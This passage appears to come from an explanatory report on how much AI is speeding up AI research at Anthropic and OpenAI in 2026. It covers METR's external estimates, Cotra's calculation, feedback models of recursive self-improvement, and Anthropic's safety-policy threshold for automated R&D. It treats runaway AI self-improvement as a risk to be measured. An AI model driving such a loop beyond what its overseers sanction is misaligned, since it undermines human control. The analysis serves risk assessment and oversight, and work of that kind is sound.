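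METR found that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. That finding concerns the compute used to train models, so it doesn't rule out a larger role for experiments. The two estimates may also differ in how they credit chips that a company bought because AI gave it more ideas to test. But if Tadepalli is right, a developer that can't get more chips will speed up much less than Anthropic did, even with equally good AI researchers.

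### When a speed-up feeds itself

AI can make research faster without starting a runaway process. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further r% improvement, and each later gain is r times the one before. If r is below 1, the gains shrink, and their total, including the first 1%, is 1/(1 − r)%.

| r | Total improvement from the first 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25% |
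| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 1.1 | Each gain is larger than the last, until something else stops the process |

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls a quantity like r the reproduction number, by analogy with the spread of a disease. This number depends on how strongly better AI speeds up research and how quickly further progress gets harder. It can pass 1 before anyone notices progress accelerating, and progress can be very fast while it is still below 1, so a doubling in the rate of progress does not by itself show that the process sustains itself.

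*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the strength of the feedback as a product of elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. Suppose a 1% better model makes researchers 1.5% more productive, but 1% more productivity makes the next model only 0.5% better. The product is 0.75, so a 1% improvement in one model leads to a 0.75% improvement in the next, and the gains die away. Cunningham and colleagues concluded from a rough calculation in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seemed to be getting stronger.

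They also allow that AI could get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at a wide range of valuable work. Research could then speed up a great deal without bringing human-level performance at most tasks much nearer.

### What the companies measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

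Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI led or collaborated closely on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. These shares don't measure how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would get done only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. A larger speed-up would have to come from the much bigger share of work on which people and AI collaborate.

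OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But by Naam's reading of OpenAI's data, AI learned to handle the company's real research tasks much more slowly than benchmark trends implied, which is a reason to doubt that progress on such work has kept up with the headlines.

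Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up the company's work rose during the autumn. Its August risk report put the speed-up at less than twofold. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter that Anthropic estimated at least 1.5-fold in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7-fold in a later one for a Haiku model. METR's figure in November was 1.9-fold. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

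### METR's estimate and its critics

METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, including results from three unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Infobae reports that they estimated the true speed-up at between 1.3- and 3-fold. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

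Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic, but according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR did not think these could explain how long it had lasted. METR based its conclusion that AI was the main cause largely on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

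Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. The calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from training compute and better software. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software contributes two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.
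2. If labour and research compute matter equally for software, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for software, which requires four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's guess for today is about ten times.

This is close to what Anthropic's employees reported. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. But METR considered these answers very weak evidence, and the automation index is another reason for caution. If 10% of the work still went at its old speed, all of it together could go at most ten times as fast, even if the other 90% took no time. Employees may have automated more by October or dropped some of the slow work, but a tenfold gain across the company would still be remarkable.

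Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, which supports part of that argument, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion. It also found that AI was mostly assisting researchers rather than working autonomously. Evidence from one year at one company, mainly on tasks that are easy to check, only weakly supports such a short forecast.

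It is also hard to tell how much of the acceleration came from the methods discussed here. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed in a reply to METR that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to say exactly how much (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He defended withholding the causes because publishing them could help other developers go faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

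Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of ordinary progress in one year, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the acceleration and that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed this threshold by 15 July. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

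On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. In the filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much faster it expects them to make its research.
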